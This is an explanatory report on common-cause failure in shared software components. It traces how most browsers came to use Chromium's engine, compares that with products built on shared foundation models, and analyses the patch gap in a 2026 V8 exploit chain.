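# Shared browser engines and shared AI models: how one component's failures reach many products

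## Browser engines, foundation models and common-mode failure

A browser engine is the part of a web browser that turns a page's source code into something a person can read, click and type into. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that many products can adapt or use it. Both cost a lot to make but little to reuse, and a few suppliers now supply the engine or model for a large share of the products in each market. Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi all run on code whose development Google leads. Similarly, a customer-service bot, a coding assistant and a contract summariser from three unconnected firms may all use the same model.

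Sharing a component saves work, but it also lets one fault reach products that look unrelated. Reliability engineers, led by those in the nuclear industry, have studied this problem for about fifty years, and security researchers took it up in 2003 under the name "monoculture".

### Blink, V8 and Chromium

People often say "Chromium" when they mean the engine, or "the engine" when they mean the whole browser. The difference matters because flaws in different parts of a browser reach different sets of products.

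Blink is the browser engine itself, also called a layout engine or rendering engine. It fetches a page's files through the browser's network code and parses the HTML, the markup that structures the page, into a tree of objects. It then uses the style rules to work out how each object should look and where it should sit, and passes the result to graphics code that draws it. Chrome for Developers' *What is Blink?* covers these stages and names the main alternatives, WebKit (used by Apple's Safari) and Gecko (used by Firefox). All three engines follow the same published standards, so most sites look much alike in them.

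Blink embeds a separate piece of software, V8, to run JavaScript, the programming language that makes pages interactive. *How Blink works*, by the Chromium engineer haraken (2018), describes what happens when a script asks for the first item inside an element of the page. V8 executes the script, a layer of generated code passes the request to Blink, and a function in Blink finds the item in the tree. V8 can also run without a browser. Node.js, which many companies use to run JavaScript on servers, contains V8, according to the V8 project's site. A flaw in V8 may therefore concern people who run servers, which is not normally true of a flaw in Blink's layout code.

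Chromium is the whole code base, with more than 39 million lines in 2026. It contains Blink and V8 along with the network code, the cache, the extension system and most of the user interface. Google publishes it as open source, and Google employees do most of the work. Chrome is Chromium with Google's branding and some closed-source components. Microsoft, Brave and other browser makers add their own parts to Chromium. Frameworks such as Electron bundle Chromium into desktop applications like Slack, so a person can have several copies running without opening a browser.

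A browser's name is not a reliable guide to its engine. Chrome uses WebKit on iPhones and iPads because Apple has long required every browser there to use it, though Apple has since dropped the rule in the European Union and Japan. A flaw in Blink or V8 alone also doesn't usually give an attacker control of the whole computer. Chromium runs both components in a sandbox, a process with very limited rights that must request files, cookies or passwords from a separate browser process. An attacker who takes over the sandboxed process usually needs a second flaw to get out of it.

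### How a product uses a foundation model

Researchers at Stanford University proposed the term "foundation model" in 2021. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A product combines those weights with what its maker adds, such as standing instructions, filters, a search tool and a screen to type into.

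In the simplest arrangement, the product sends text over a network to the model provider's servers and receives text back, and the weights never leave the provider. If the provider changes the model behind a given name, the product's behaviour can change the same day, even if its maker has changed nothing. Many providers offer dated versions that stay fixed until the provider retires them. If the servers go down, the product stops working unless its maker has a fallback.

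A firm can also fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of the firm's own examples, such as a few thousand old support tickets with good replies. Fine-tuning changes how the model performs that task but leaves most of its earlier learning in place, so the original model's weaknesses can carry over along with its strengths. The fine-tuned model often still runs on the provider's servers, in which case an outage there takes it down too.

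A firm that uses an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs them on machines it owns or rents. The developer cannot switch that copy off, and an outage at the developer does not affect it, but the firm gets none of the developer's corrections until it downloads a newer version. This arrangement is the closest to how Brave and Vivaldi use Chromium. They build their browsers on a copy of its code and keep taking newer copies as the original changes.

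### Common-mode failure and cascade

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once from a single shared cause. For example, every power line in a district might use the same badly designed switch, and all the switches might freeze on the same cold night. In a cascade, one system's failure causes others to fail, as when a power line trips and its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload and trip in turn.

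Nuclear engineers distinguish failures that share a cause from failures that spread from one component to another. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, defines a common-cause event as one in which a shared cause directly leaves two or more components in a failed state at about the same time. That cause cannot be the failure of another component. An NRC glossary of risk terms reserves "common-mode" for cases in which the components also fail in the same manner, uses "common-cause" for the wider class, and notes that people often confuse the two terms. The wider term is more useful for software products because the same flaw may crash one browser and leak a password from another.

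*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching material on safety systems, splits the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic defect or event. The coupling factor is whatever the units have in common that exposes all of them to it. Examples include "same software", same location and same maintenance staff. An engineer can address the root cause by making the component better, or the coupling factor by making the units less alike.

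Cutting the links between systems can stop a cascade, as when a grid operator isolates a region, but it does little against a common-mode failure because every unit already contains the cause.

### The beta-factor model

The usual way of putting a number on shared causes dates from 1975 and the engineer K. N. Fleming. In the beta-factor model each unit's failure rate λ has two parts, one for causes that strike the unit alone and one for causes that strike every unit together:

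λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. Equivalently, it is the probability that the other units have failed from the same cause, given that one has failed.

Ten products might each fail with probability 1/100 in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is (1/100)^10, or 10^-20, which is about once in eight billion billion years. If instead β = 0.1, the shared cause acts with probability 0.1 × 1/100, or 10^-3, in any month, and all ten products fail when it does. They therefore all fail together about once in 83 years. Coincidences among the independent failures add a few times 10^-21 to the monthly probability, a negligible amount.

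Ten products that each have a 1/100 chance of failing in a given month produce an expected 0.1 failures a month with or without a shared component, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. With the shared component, the proportion of months with at least one failure falls slightly, from 9.6 percent to 8.7 percent, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. A firm that watches only its own product would notice no change, since that product's failure rate stays the same. The change matters to anyone counting on at least one of the ten to be working, such as a hospital that has signed up a second supplier as a backup.

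Adding more backups hardly helps. With twenty products, the independent figure drops to 10^-40, but the shared one stays at 10^-3. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point with safety sensors that engineers test at intervals of length τ. When one of two sensors must work, the average probability that the pair fails when needed is about [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2. When two of three must work, the first term becomes [(1 − β)λτ]², but the second, which represents shared failures, remains βλτ/2.

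The checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the valves and switches they control, and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units in between. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, gives values from 0.1 to 30 percent. Both rely on expert scores for industrial equipment, and critics of the IEC checklist find its scores somewhat arbitrary. Engineers have also applied the method to software, as in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), which covers digital control systems, but the industrial ranges do not establish a value for browsers or chatbots. Where ten products contain the same engine, β for engine flaws could be far above 0.1. The conclusion does not depend on the exact value, because even β = 0.01 gives a joint failure probability of 10^-4, sixteen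 orders of magnitude above the independent case.

A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a shared cause always takes down every unit. In practice, one maker may have switched off the faulty feature, and another may have installed the fix a day earlier. The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, allows for this by giving each unit some probability of surviving a shared shock. Suppose shocks come with probability 2/1000 a month and each product has an even chance of surviving one. Each product's failure rate is the same as before, but the chance of losing all ten falls to about two in a million. The chance of losing five or more at once is a little over one in a thousand. Small differences between products can therefore make total failure very unlikely, while large partial failures remain about as common as total failures were under the simpler model.

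### The monoculture argument of 2003

On 24 September 2003, seven security specialists applied this kind of reasoning, without the algebra, to Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They started from its market share, which was 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all computers therefore had the same vulnerabilities, and an attacker who could get into one could get into most. They argued that the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread so fast because the next machine was so predictable. Redundancy protects against random faults, but a second computer with the same vulnerability is no protection against an attack that can reach both. They concluded that the defence had to be diversity, for the same reason that farmers plant more than one crop.

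They called the spread of such worms "cascade failure", and in part it was, since each infected machine went on to infect others. But the worms could spread only because the machines all had the same flaw. Slammer combined both mechanisms, the cascade and the shared flaw, and diversity addresses the shared flaw.

The report mixed this argument with a claim that Microsoft's software was unusually bad. Geer and colleagues assumed that complexity grows with the square of code volume and put Microsoft's code at four to six times the volume of its competitors'. Their "default assumption" was therefore that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws, but they gave no flaw counts to support this. The monoculture argument does not depend on the claim, because any failure of an operating system used on 94 percent of machines would affect all of them together, even if the system were excellent.

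Their remedy was a rule that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, which they said would "moot monoculture risk". The beta-factor example suggests a more modest benefit. If the ten products are split into two groups of five, each with its own shared cause of failure at 1/1000 a month, the chance of losing all ten falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million, but the chance of losing at least one group doubles to two in a thousand. That is probably a good trade-off for a country's hospitals as a whole, but it does not help a hospital in the half that fails.

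In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any popular system draws attackers, and that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was larger. If he was right, diversity would not reduce the number of attacks. But the dispute was about how many machines one attack could bring down, and diversity could still reduce that.

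The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade association that published the report, had already used the word "monoculture" in lobbying the European Union, although Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, reported it as a new term. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake after the report came out. Microsoft later planned to add diversity within the monoculture itself. In March 2006, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack prepared on one machine would be less likely to work unchanged on the next.

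### Flaws, decisions and outages

Geer and colleagues were thinking mainly of one shared cause, a flaw in the component. A flaw can sit unnoticed in every copy for years, and the damage then depends on how quickly each firm that builds on the component gets the repair to its users.

The owner of a component can also cause trouble knowingly, by removing a function that a downstream product relies on. Geer and colleagues complained that Microsoft could change the interfaces between its programs at will. The beta-factor model fits such decisions badly because they are not random events with a monthly rate. Owners tend to announce them, so downstream makers can prepare and, where the licence allows, fork the code (keep a copy and develop it separately).

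Finally, the component can become unavailable, which is a greater risk for many AI products than for browsers. If Google's servers went down for a day, Brave would still open web pages because the engine is already on the user's computer. A product that calls a model over the network has no local copy of it, so the product stops responding when the provider's servers go down.

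## How most browsers came to share one engine, 2001–2020

In 2001 Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera each had their own browser engine, and a group of volunteers had a fourth, KHTML. By 2020 Microsoft and Opera had replaced theirs with an engine that is descended from KHTML and controlled by Google. Both companies explained their decisions publicly, mostly citing cost and sites that didn't work properly in their browsers. These were good reasons for each company individually, but every switch made the remaining engines harder to sustain.

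### From KHTML to Chrome

KHTML was the browser engine of KDE, a volunteer project that makes a free desktop for Linux. Lars Knoll rewrote it in 1999, according to *Opera and WebKit* (Wium Lie, 2013), a message to WebKit's developers. Apple copied KHTML in 2001 and developed the copy separately as WebKit, which became Safari's engine. When Apple announced Safari in January 2003, Don Melton, who managed the project, told KHTML's developers that Apple had chosen their engine because it followed the standards and was easy to work on, having fewer than 140,000 lines of code. KHTML's licence allowed the copy on condition that Apple published its changes to the engine, so others could copy WebKit in turn.

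Google chose WebKit as Chrome's engine. Fisher (2008), in *Chrome <3s WebKit*, wrote that Google knew from the start that it didn't want to create another engine, because web developers already had enough trouble making their pages work for everyone. Google was familiar with this problem because it made many web pages itself. The engine had to be open source, work inside a sandbox, and be light, because Chrome would run many copies of it at once in separate processes. Google's Android engineers, who were already using WebKit, recommended it.

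For the next five years Apple and Google shared the work on WebKit, and the iPhone and Android both came with browsers that used it. Developers could test a phone site in WebKit and reach most people with a modern phone.

### Why Opera gave up Presto

Opera had written its own engine, Presto. On 13 February 2013 it announced that it had 300 million monthly users and that its new products would use WebKit and V8 from Chromium. Opera's *300 Million Users and Move to WebKit* promised users better compatibility, especially with mobile sites, many of which "have only been tested in WebKit browsers".

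CSS, the language of a page's style rules, shows how that kind of testing hurts a rival engine. Browser makers used to put a prefix on the name of an experimental style feature. Rounded corners were `-webkit-border-radius` in WebKit and `-moz-border-radius` in Firefox, and Opera's prefix was `-o-`. Careful developers wrote every version plus the plain `border-radius`, but a developer who tested only on an iPhone wrote just the WebKit version, saw rounded corners and stopped there. Presto could draw rounded corners, but it didn't recognise the WebKit name, so it skipped the line and drew square ones. Square corners were harmless, but Presto also skipped prefixed layout features, which could wreck the page.

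To handle pages written for WebKit, Opera released a test version of its mobile browser in April 2012 that accepted some `-webkit-` features, and Mozilla built similar support into Firefox in 2016. But a page that uses a prefixed feature may also rely on exactly how WebKit implements it, including its quirks, so rival browsers have to copy those details too.

Some sites also check the name a browser sends with each request and give unfamiliar browsers a different page. This still happens. Ladybird (2026), a monthly report from a project writing a new engine, listed nytimes.com and cnn.com among the sites that sent its browser broken content. Both displayed properly once the browser left its own name out of its requests.

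All this work takes about the same effort whether an engine has three million users or three billion. Opera's chief technology officer, Håkon Wium Lie, said in the company's press release that it made more sense for its experts to improve WebKit and Chromium than to develop Opera's own engine further. Bruce Lawson, who spoke for the company to web developers, said in List Apart's *Bruce Lawson on Opera’s Move to WebKit* that the reason for the switch was to free Opera's developers to work on new features.

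### How one exit affects the others

Opera's switch did not take a single user away from Firefox, but it probably still made Firefox's position worse. An invented example helps here.

Suppose a shop earns $1 million a year through its website. Making the site work outside the leading engine costs $25,000 a year, nearly all of it spent on finding and replacing code that only the leading engine accepts. Once the code follows the standards, it works in the other engines at almost no extra cost. Two small browsers, each with its own engine, each bring in 2 percent of the shop's earnings, so the work protects $40,000 a year and is worth doing. Then one of those browsers switches to the leading engine, and its users get a working site without that work. The other browser still brings in 2 percent, but that $20,000 is less than the work costs, so the shop stops doing it.

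The example is exaggerated, since a shop rarely loses every sale when a page displays badly. But it shows why a small engine benefits from the existence of other small engines, even when they compete for the same users.

Some web developers saw the danger at once. Roselli (2013), in *Opera*, collected reactions from the day the company announced its move to WebKit. Eric Meyer, an author of books on CSS, wrote that WebKit was becoming to browsers what Microsoft Word was to word processors. Lea Verou compared WebKit to Internet Explorer 6, which won Microsoft the browser market in the early 2000s and then went almost unchanged for years. In *Opera hits 300 million users, promptly moves to WebKit* (Cooper, 2013), Opera comes across as tired of working against a web made for Chrome and Safari.

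Lawson told A List Apart that the monoculture argument had been a worry at first, but that the variety within WebKit had settled it. One count had found 19 versions of WebKit on mobile devices alone, and the companies behind them competed with each other, so WebKit seemed unlikely to stagnate as Internet Explorer 6 had.

### Blink and the price of a fork

Seven weeks later Google left the WebKit project. Barth (2013), in *Blink*, explained that Chromium split its work among processes differently from other WebKit browsers, and that supporting both designs had made the code more complex and slowed everybody down. Google would therefore develop its own copy, called Blink, and expected to remove seven build systems and more than 7,000 files immediately, about 4.5 million lines in all. Another reason was that Google was unhappy with how much Apple's interests drove WebKit, according to *PPK on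 Blink*, List Apart's summary of a post by the browser researcher Peter-Paul Koch.

Barth argued that having several engines would encourage innovation and make the web healthier. In 2008 Google had counted another engine as a burden on web developers. Both arguments have some merit, but Google's place in the market had changed. In 2008 Chrome was new and needed existing sites to work in it. By 2013 it was the most used browser in the world on some counts, and developers were going to test in whatever engine it used. The fork also changed very little for them at first. Blink kept the existing `-webkit-` names and added no prefix of its own, and peter.sh's *Welcoming Blink, Chromium’s new open source rendering engine* (2013), by a WebKit contributor, described the web as less fragmented than ever.

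Opera followed Google to Blink. As Lawson had pointed out in February, Opera was legally free to add or remove anything it liked in its own fork. But Opera had just given up its engine to avoid the work of maintaining one, and maintaining WebKit or Blink by itself would have brought that work back.

Google had the expertise to maintain its own fork of WebKit. It had contributed more changes to WebKit than any other company since late 2009, so it already employed people who understood the code and could find and fix flaws without Apple's help. Forking also saved Google work, because it could delete whatever Chrome didn't need.

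A small browser maker can copy Chromium in an afternoon, but it then has 39 million lines of other people's code to maintain. If it stops taking Google's updates, it has to fix every flaw in that code and add every new feature that popular sites begin to use. If it keeps taking them, as Brave and Vivaldi do, Google does most of that work, but the maker has to refit its own changes whenever Google rewrites the code around them. A small maker's fork therefore becomes harder to maintain the further it moves from Chromium, whereas Google's fork became easier to maintain as it moved away from WebKit. A small fork that changes enough for pages to behave differently ends up in the same position as Presto.

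As for the dispute of February 2013, Lawson was right that the shared engine would not stagnate. Google kept adding to Blink, where Microsoft had let Internet Explorer 6 sit. The variety that had reassured Lawson didn't last, however. It depended on rival companies working on one code base, and the largest of them had walked out within two months. (Google's control of Chromium since then is the subject of the section on Manifest V3.)

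### Microsoft replaces EdgeHTML

Microsoft was one of the richest software companies in the world, so a lack of money makes its exit harder to explain than a small browser maker's. It had made a new engine, EdgeHTML, for its 2015 Edge browser by cutting old code out of Internet Explorer's engine. Microsoft (2016) published a chart of its internal tests on popular sites, which shows that EdgeHTML passed far fewer of them than Internet Explorer did in August 2014. Internet Explorer had relied on a list of sites for which it imitated its own older versions, and EdgeHTML did without the list. Even with Microsoft's resources, EdgeHTML did not catch up until July 2015, about a year later.

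On 6 December 2018 Microsoft announced that Edge on the desktop would move to Chromium. Its main reasons were better compatibility for users and fewer engines for developers to test in (Microsoft, 2018). Google had said much the same about WebKit ten years before. Microsoft also wanted to update Edge more often on every supported version of Windows and to bring it to the Mac. It promised to contribute to Chromium, with work on accessibility, touch screens and ARM processors. Another attraction was the much larger stock of extensions that developers had written for Chromium browsers. Edge's own store had just over 230 almost three years after the browser began to support extensions, according to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Adds Edge Web Browser to Its Open Source Development List* (2018). The new Edge came out in January 2020.

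Mozilla now had the only major engine outside the family that began with KHTML. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, Mozilla's chief executive, Chris Beard, said that Microsoft was handing Google control of still more of online life. He conceded that the decision might make business sense, but he feared that developers would stop caring whether their sites worked in anything but Chromium, as many had stopped caring about anything but Internet Explorer around 2000.

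Microsoft could have kept funding its own engine, EdgeHTML, indefinitely, but it seems the money would have gone mainly toward making its browser behave like Chrome, and Chromium already did that for free.

### Shares of use in 2026

Firms that measure browser use report shares by browser, so calculating an engine's share means adding up the shares of the browsers that use it. The most recent worldwide figures come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for July to September 2026, and its *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) adds Firefox. Expanded Ramblings' *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* (2026) gives January figures from another firm, Statcounter, which lists more of the smaller browsers separately.

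| Engine | Cloudflare, July–September 2026 (TechnologyChecker) | Statcounter, January 2026 (Expanded Ramblings) |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 75.5% (Chrome, Edge) | 75.9% (Chrome, Edge, Samsung Internet, Opera) |
| WebKit | 17.8% (Safari) | 18.0% (Safari) |
| Gecko | 3.7% (Firefox) | 2.6% (Firefox) |
| Everything else | about 3% | about 3.6% |

Blink's share is therefore about three quarters. This figure is too high in that it includes Chrome on iPhones, which uses WebKit. It also omits some smaller Blink browsers, which lowers it. Digital Matters' *Browser Engines in 2026* (2026) lists Brave, Vivaldi, Arc and Dia as Blink browsers, but the table counts them, if at all, under "everything else".

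The Cloudflare figures count requests for pages and files, not people, and include only requests that Cloudflare attributes to humans. Automated traffic rose from 33 to 40 percent of all requests during September, and TechnologyChecker warns that this also disturbed the human figures, with Safari's affected most.

Because of WebKit's 18 percent share, the shop in the example cannot test in Blink alone if it wants customers with iPhones. The fixes it makes for Safari often help Firefox as well. Much of WebKit's share comes from Apple's rule that iPhone browsers use WebKit (see the section on Safari's 2022 flaw).

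Firefox has a larger share of use on desktop computers than on phones. *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026) puts its desktop share at 5.64 percent in November 2026, down from the previous month but up from 4.26 percent a year earlier. Cloudflare's desktop figure for the third quarter is higher, at 7.4 percent.

### New engines and AI coding agents

Two projects are building engines that did not start as copies of an existing one. Servo, which began at Mozilla, offers developers an engine to embed in other applications. It shares some parts with Firefox, including the code that runs JavaScript. The project is still adding basic features. Servo (2026) reported that it turned on CSS Grid, a common way of laying out a page, by default in August 2026, whereas the major browsers did so in 2017. The number of code changes rose from 417 in August to 588 in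 October, a record for the project according to Servo (2026).

Ladybird is further along. It started as a simple web page viewer in SerenityOS, a hobbyist operating system, and a non-profit funded by sponsors and donors now develops it. In 2025 it had seven paid full-time engineers, according to the project's FAQ, quoted in Slashdot's *SerenityOS Creator Is Building an Independent, Standards-First Browser Called 'Ladybird'*.

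Ladybird publishes its score on the Web Platform Tests, a shared collection of more than two million small automatic checks on whether a browser follows the standards. These scores can help measure the effect of AI coding agents, programs that write and test code with little supervision. Ladybird passed 1,972,556 checks at the end of November 2025 (Ladybird, 2025) and gained an average of about 13,650 a month over the next ten months. In October 2026 it gained 75,650. Ladybird (2026) attributes most of that gain to five days in which the developers pointed agents at the tests and told them to fill in what was missing. The score rose by about 60,000 in those five days, which would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate.

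At the end of October, Ladybird scored 2,184,722, just behind Firefox (2,189,315) and ahead of the preview version of Safari (2,172,990). Its score was 97 percent of Chrome's (2,244,397).

In an earlier case, Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, used two agents to translate about 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine from the programming language C++ to Rust in two weeks. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, estimates that the work would have taken "multiple months" by hand, and reports that none of about 65,000 tests got worse. Translation suits agents unusually well because the old code shows exactly what the new code should produce. Kling also guided the agents closely, with hundreds of small instructions.

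Experiments that built a browser from scratch are harder to interpret. The coding company Cursor used as many as 2,000 agents at a time to build a browser called FastRender, and they produced over a million lines of code in a few weeks. It could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly and with JavaScript switched off. Its engineer said it was never meant for real use (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*), and Cursor's chief executive said that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Annoyed by the publicity, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes then used a single agent to build a basic page renderer in three days, with 20,000 lines of code (Willison, 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). Given the gap between the two projects, line count is a poor measure of how much of a browser has been built.

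So agents have measurably cut the time needed to write parts of an engine, at least where a published standard describes the right behaviour and a test can check it. That weakens the argument Opera made in 2013, because most of the work Opera wanted to avoid was of this kind. The speedup doesn't help with sites that send broken pages to unfamiliar browsers.

Security is also much harder to test than visual features such as rounded corners. Ladybird released its first public test version on 23 November 2026, having aimed for that summer. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird is now in alpha*, warned that some sites would fail and that the browser would sometimes crash, and made no promises about security. The programmer Simon Willison found that most sites worked. But browsers are hard to secure, and Willison (2026), in *Ladybird’s first alpha release*, ruled out using Ladybird to sign in to GitHub,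 Gmail or any other sensitive account.

Code that takes little effort to produce has also created a new problem for Ladybird. *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) announced that the project stopped accepting changes from the public in June 2026. A large contribution used to be a reasonable sign of good faith because it took real effort, but Kling no longer thought it was. The maintainers are now responsible for every line themselves.

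Ladybird shares some code with its rivals, although its engine and Chrome's have separate origins. It draws graphics with Skia, shapes text with HarfBuzz and plays video with ffmpeg, all of which Chrome also uses. In August it switched to a JPEG XL image decoder that Chrome and Firefox are also adopting. A flaw in any of these libraries could affect both Ladybird and Chrome.

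## The Chrome flaw of September 2026 and the browsers that inherited it

On 3 September 2026 Google fixed a flaw in V8 (CVE-2026-85046) that espionage groups had been exploiting for at least six days. Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi had the flaw too because they contain the same V8.

A security researcher, Salvatore Gulizia, had reported the flaw to Google on 4 August and received $1,000, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*. Google's engineers took three days to write a fix and add it to V8's public source code, but Chrome's users waited another 27 days to receive it. Proofpoint, a security company that tracked the attacks, saw its first one on 28 August, three weeks into that wait, according to its report *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026).

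### Type confusion and the sandbox

A computer's memory holds only numbers, so a program has to keep track of what each one stands for. The number 5,000 might be a price or the memory address of a picture. In a type confusion, the program treats one kind of value as another. If it treats an address as an ordinary number, a script can read the address and learn where the browser stores data. A script can also direct the browser to a memory location of its choice if the program treats an ordinary number as an address.

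V8 is prone to this mistake because of how it speeds up JavaScript. A JavaScript list can mix whole numbers, text and other objects, and checking every item would be slow. V8 therefore tracks what a list usually contains and compiles faster code for that kind of item. The fast code for sorting a list had a flaw that could make it treat references to objects as small whole numbers. A web page could trigger the flaw, so a victim only had to open a link.

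The sandbox limited what the attackers could do. The catalogue entry, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026), states that the flaw let an attacker run code "inside the sandbox", where the code could not open the user's files. The attackers needed two more flaws to get out. One, CVE-2026-87491, let them cross an inner barrier that V8 puts around the memory scripts use. The other, in Windows, let them take over the rest of the computer, but only on some versions of Windows 10, the first release of Windows 11 and two releases of Windows Server. On a current version of Windows 11, the attack would have stopped in the sandbox.

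The shared engine therefore exposed all the browsers to the first step of the attack, but differences between operating systems protected many of the computers. That protection depended on which Windows flaw the attackers happened to have.

They emailed their links to chosen people. CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days* reports that Proofpoint directly observed fewer than 20 targeted organisations, though its researcher Mark Kelly thought the true number was much higher. The targets included American mining and aerospace companies and government bodies in South-East Asia. The first group, which American prosecutors have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, installed a browser extension that posed as Google's Gemini assistant and recorded what the victim typed. Its installer searched the computer for Chrome, Edge, Brave and Vivaldi.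 Those browsers share Chromium's extension system as well as its engine, so the group did not have to write a separate extension for each.

### The patch gap

In an open-source project, a fix is public as soon as an engineer adds it to the main code. Anyone can compare the new code with the old and see which part of the program was wrong, and often why. Users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between the fix becoming public and their installing a release that contains it.

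Attackers exploited the sorting flaw during that gap. It was a zero-day for users, since no browser they could download had the fix, but the fix had been public since 7 August. The fix for the second V8 flaw was public too. Proofpoint thinks whoever made the attack kit, which it named BlueMoon, probably worked backwards from the two fixes.

The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly good. The attackers set up their servers on the day of each campaign or a few days before. They relied on an older Windows attack that ruled out many potential victims. Their activity peaked on 2 and 3 September, just before Chrome's update. Attackers who knew of a secret flaw and had plenty of time would probably have been more careful.

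Kelly told Martin (2026), in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, that a gap of four weeks used to be "pretty reasonable" because attackers rarely turned a fix into a working attack that fast. Kelly thinks this has changed, partly because AI models are good at analysing Chromium's public code. BlueMoon's code contained long comments about earlier failed attempts and referred to a handover document of the kind AI agents use to pass work from one session to the next. Proofpoint regards these as signs of AI help but not proof.

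At least four groups of attackers used practically identical copies of the kit, so they too shared a component and its weakness. By default, every copy downloaded its final program with the same conspicuous command, which gave security software several chances to detect the attack.

Google could have released the fix sooner. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that Google moves fixes from the main code into the version people are using according to their severity. Google rated the sorting flaw High, one step below Critical. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) describes an update at the start of September that repaired 26 other flaws, including a Critical one in graphics code that Google had found on 14 August, ten days after Gulizia's report. The first repaired version of V8 in OSV's record belongs to Chrome 153,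 so the sorting fix would probably have reached users with that version on 8 September if Google had not learned of the attacks.

Some ranking is unavoidable when hundreds of fixes are waiting, but it relies on guessing which flaws attackers will choose. In this case, they chose one that Google had not ranked first.

### How long the other browsers took

Opera's *Update your browser* and Vivaldi's release note both name the flaw and the versions that fix it. Both companies released their updates on 4 September, the day after Chrome's, according to Smith's *Chrome CVE-2026-85046*. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Brave issues urgent emergency patch for actively exploited zero day* that Brave had released an emergency update by 5 September.

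Edge's fix is harder to date. When Smith checked, Microsoft's security notes for its 2 September release did not mention the flaw. A forum thread that records Edge releases, *Microsoft Edge Stable (Chromium) Now Available for Download*, dates Edge 153 to 10 September. That version is based on Chromium 153, which has the fix, but Microsoft may have fixed Edge earlier.

| Browser | Version with the fix | Release date | Days since the fix became public |
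|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 152.0.7977.82 | 3 September | 27 |
| Opera | Opera One 135.0.5973.92 | 4 September | 28 |
| Vivaldi | 8.2 with Chromium 152.0.7977.112 | 4 September | 28 |
| Brave | Emergency desktop update | By 5 September | 29 at most |
| Edge | 153.0.4234.32 or earlier | By 10 September | 34 at most |

Most of the delay came before Chrome's own release, which took Google 27 days. Downstream browsers added little to this; Opera and Vivaldi, for example, took one more day. The extra days still mattered, because any other attacker could learn from Google's announcement on 3 September that the flaw was worth studying.

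The slowest company varies from flaw to flaw, and a company's size seems a poor guide to how quickly it will pass on a repair. In March 2026 attackers were using two Chromium flaws, CVE-2026-3909 and CVE-2026-3910, whose catalogue entries appeared on 12 March. The next day Vivaldi (2026) released an update that it lists as fixing both. Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-3910 that same day, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft Edge security advisory (AV26-243)* (2026), but Mondoo's *MS EDGE 2026 03 16* (2026) shows that it did not fix CVE-2026-3909 until 16 March. Microsoft fixed another exploited flaw, CVE-2026-11645, on 9 June, according to Mondoo's *MS EDGE 2026 06 09* (2026), and Opera announced its fix two days later.

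Users can also remain vulnerable after a fix is released. Google sends out updates over days or weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*, and the new code does not run until the user restarts the browser. The US government gave its civilian agencies until 18 September to install the fix.

Checking whether a browser has the fix can be confusing because each company numbers its versions differently. WA SOC's *Chromium V8 Type Confusion* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory, listed Edge, Brave and Vivaldi as affected but gave only Chrome's version numbers. A Vivaldi user who saw "8.2" could not tell from the advisory whether that version included the fix.

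### What Chromium keeps private

Chromium's developers keep a bug report private even after the fix is public. The report may contain the finder's explanation and an example page that triggers the flaw, which would save an attacker much work. The *Chrome Security FAQ* says security reports will be made public about 14 weeks after the fix enters the code, with a few exceptions, such as details that would identify a finder who wants to stay anonymous. For the sorting flaw, the 14 weeks ended on 13 November.

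Chrome alone would not need that long. According to the FAQ, the wait exists because many flaws also affect other products, and publishing a report before those products have a fix would put their users at risk. According to its release notes, Google may also withhold details of a flaw in an outside library until other projects that depend on the library have fixed it.

Some outsiders can apply to see the reports early: companies whose products are based on Chromium, distributors of operating systems that include it, and people who contribute significantly to fixing its flaws. Making antivirus software does not qualify a company, even though its customers might benefit.

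This secrecy gives only modest protection, because a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the public fix. The person who found the flaw also doesn't have to keep it secret. Gulizia had published a detailed explanation by 9 September, when Proofpoint linked to it, about two months before the end of the 14 weeks.

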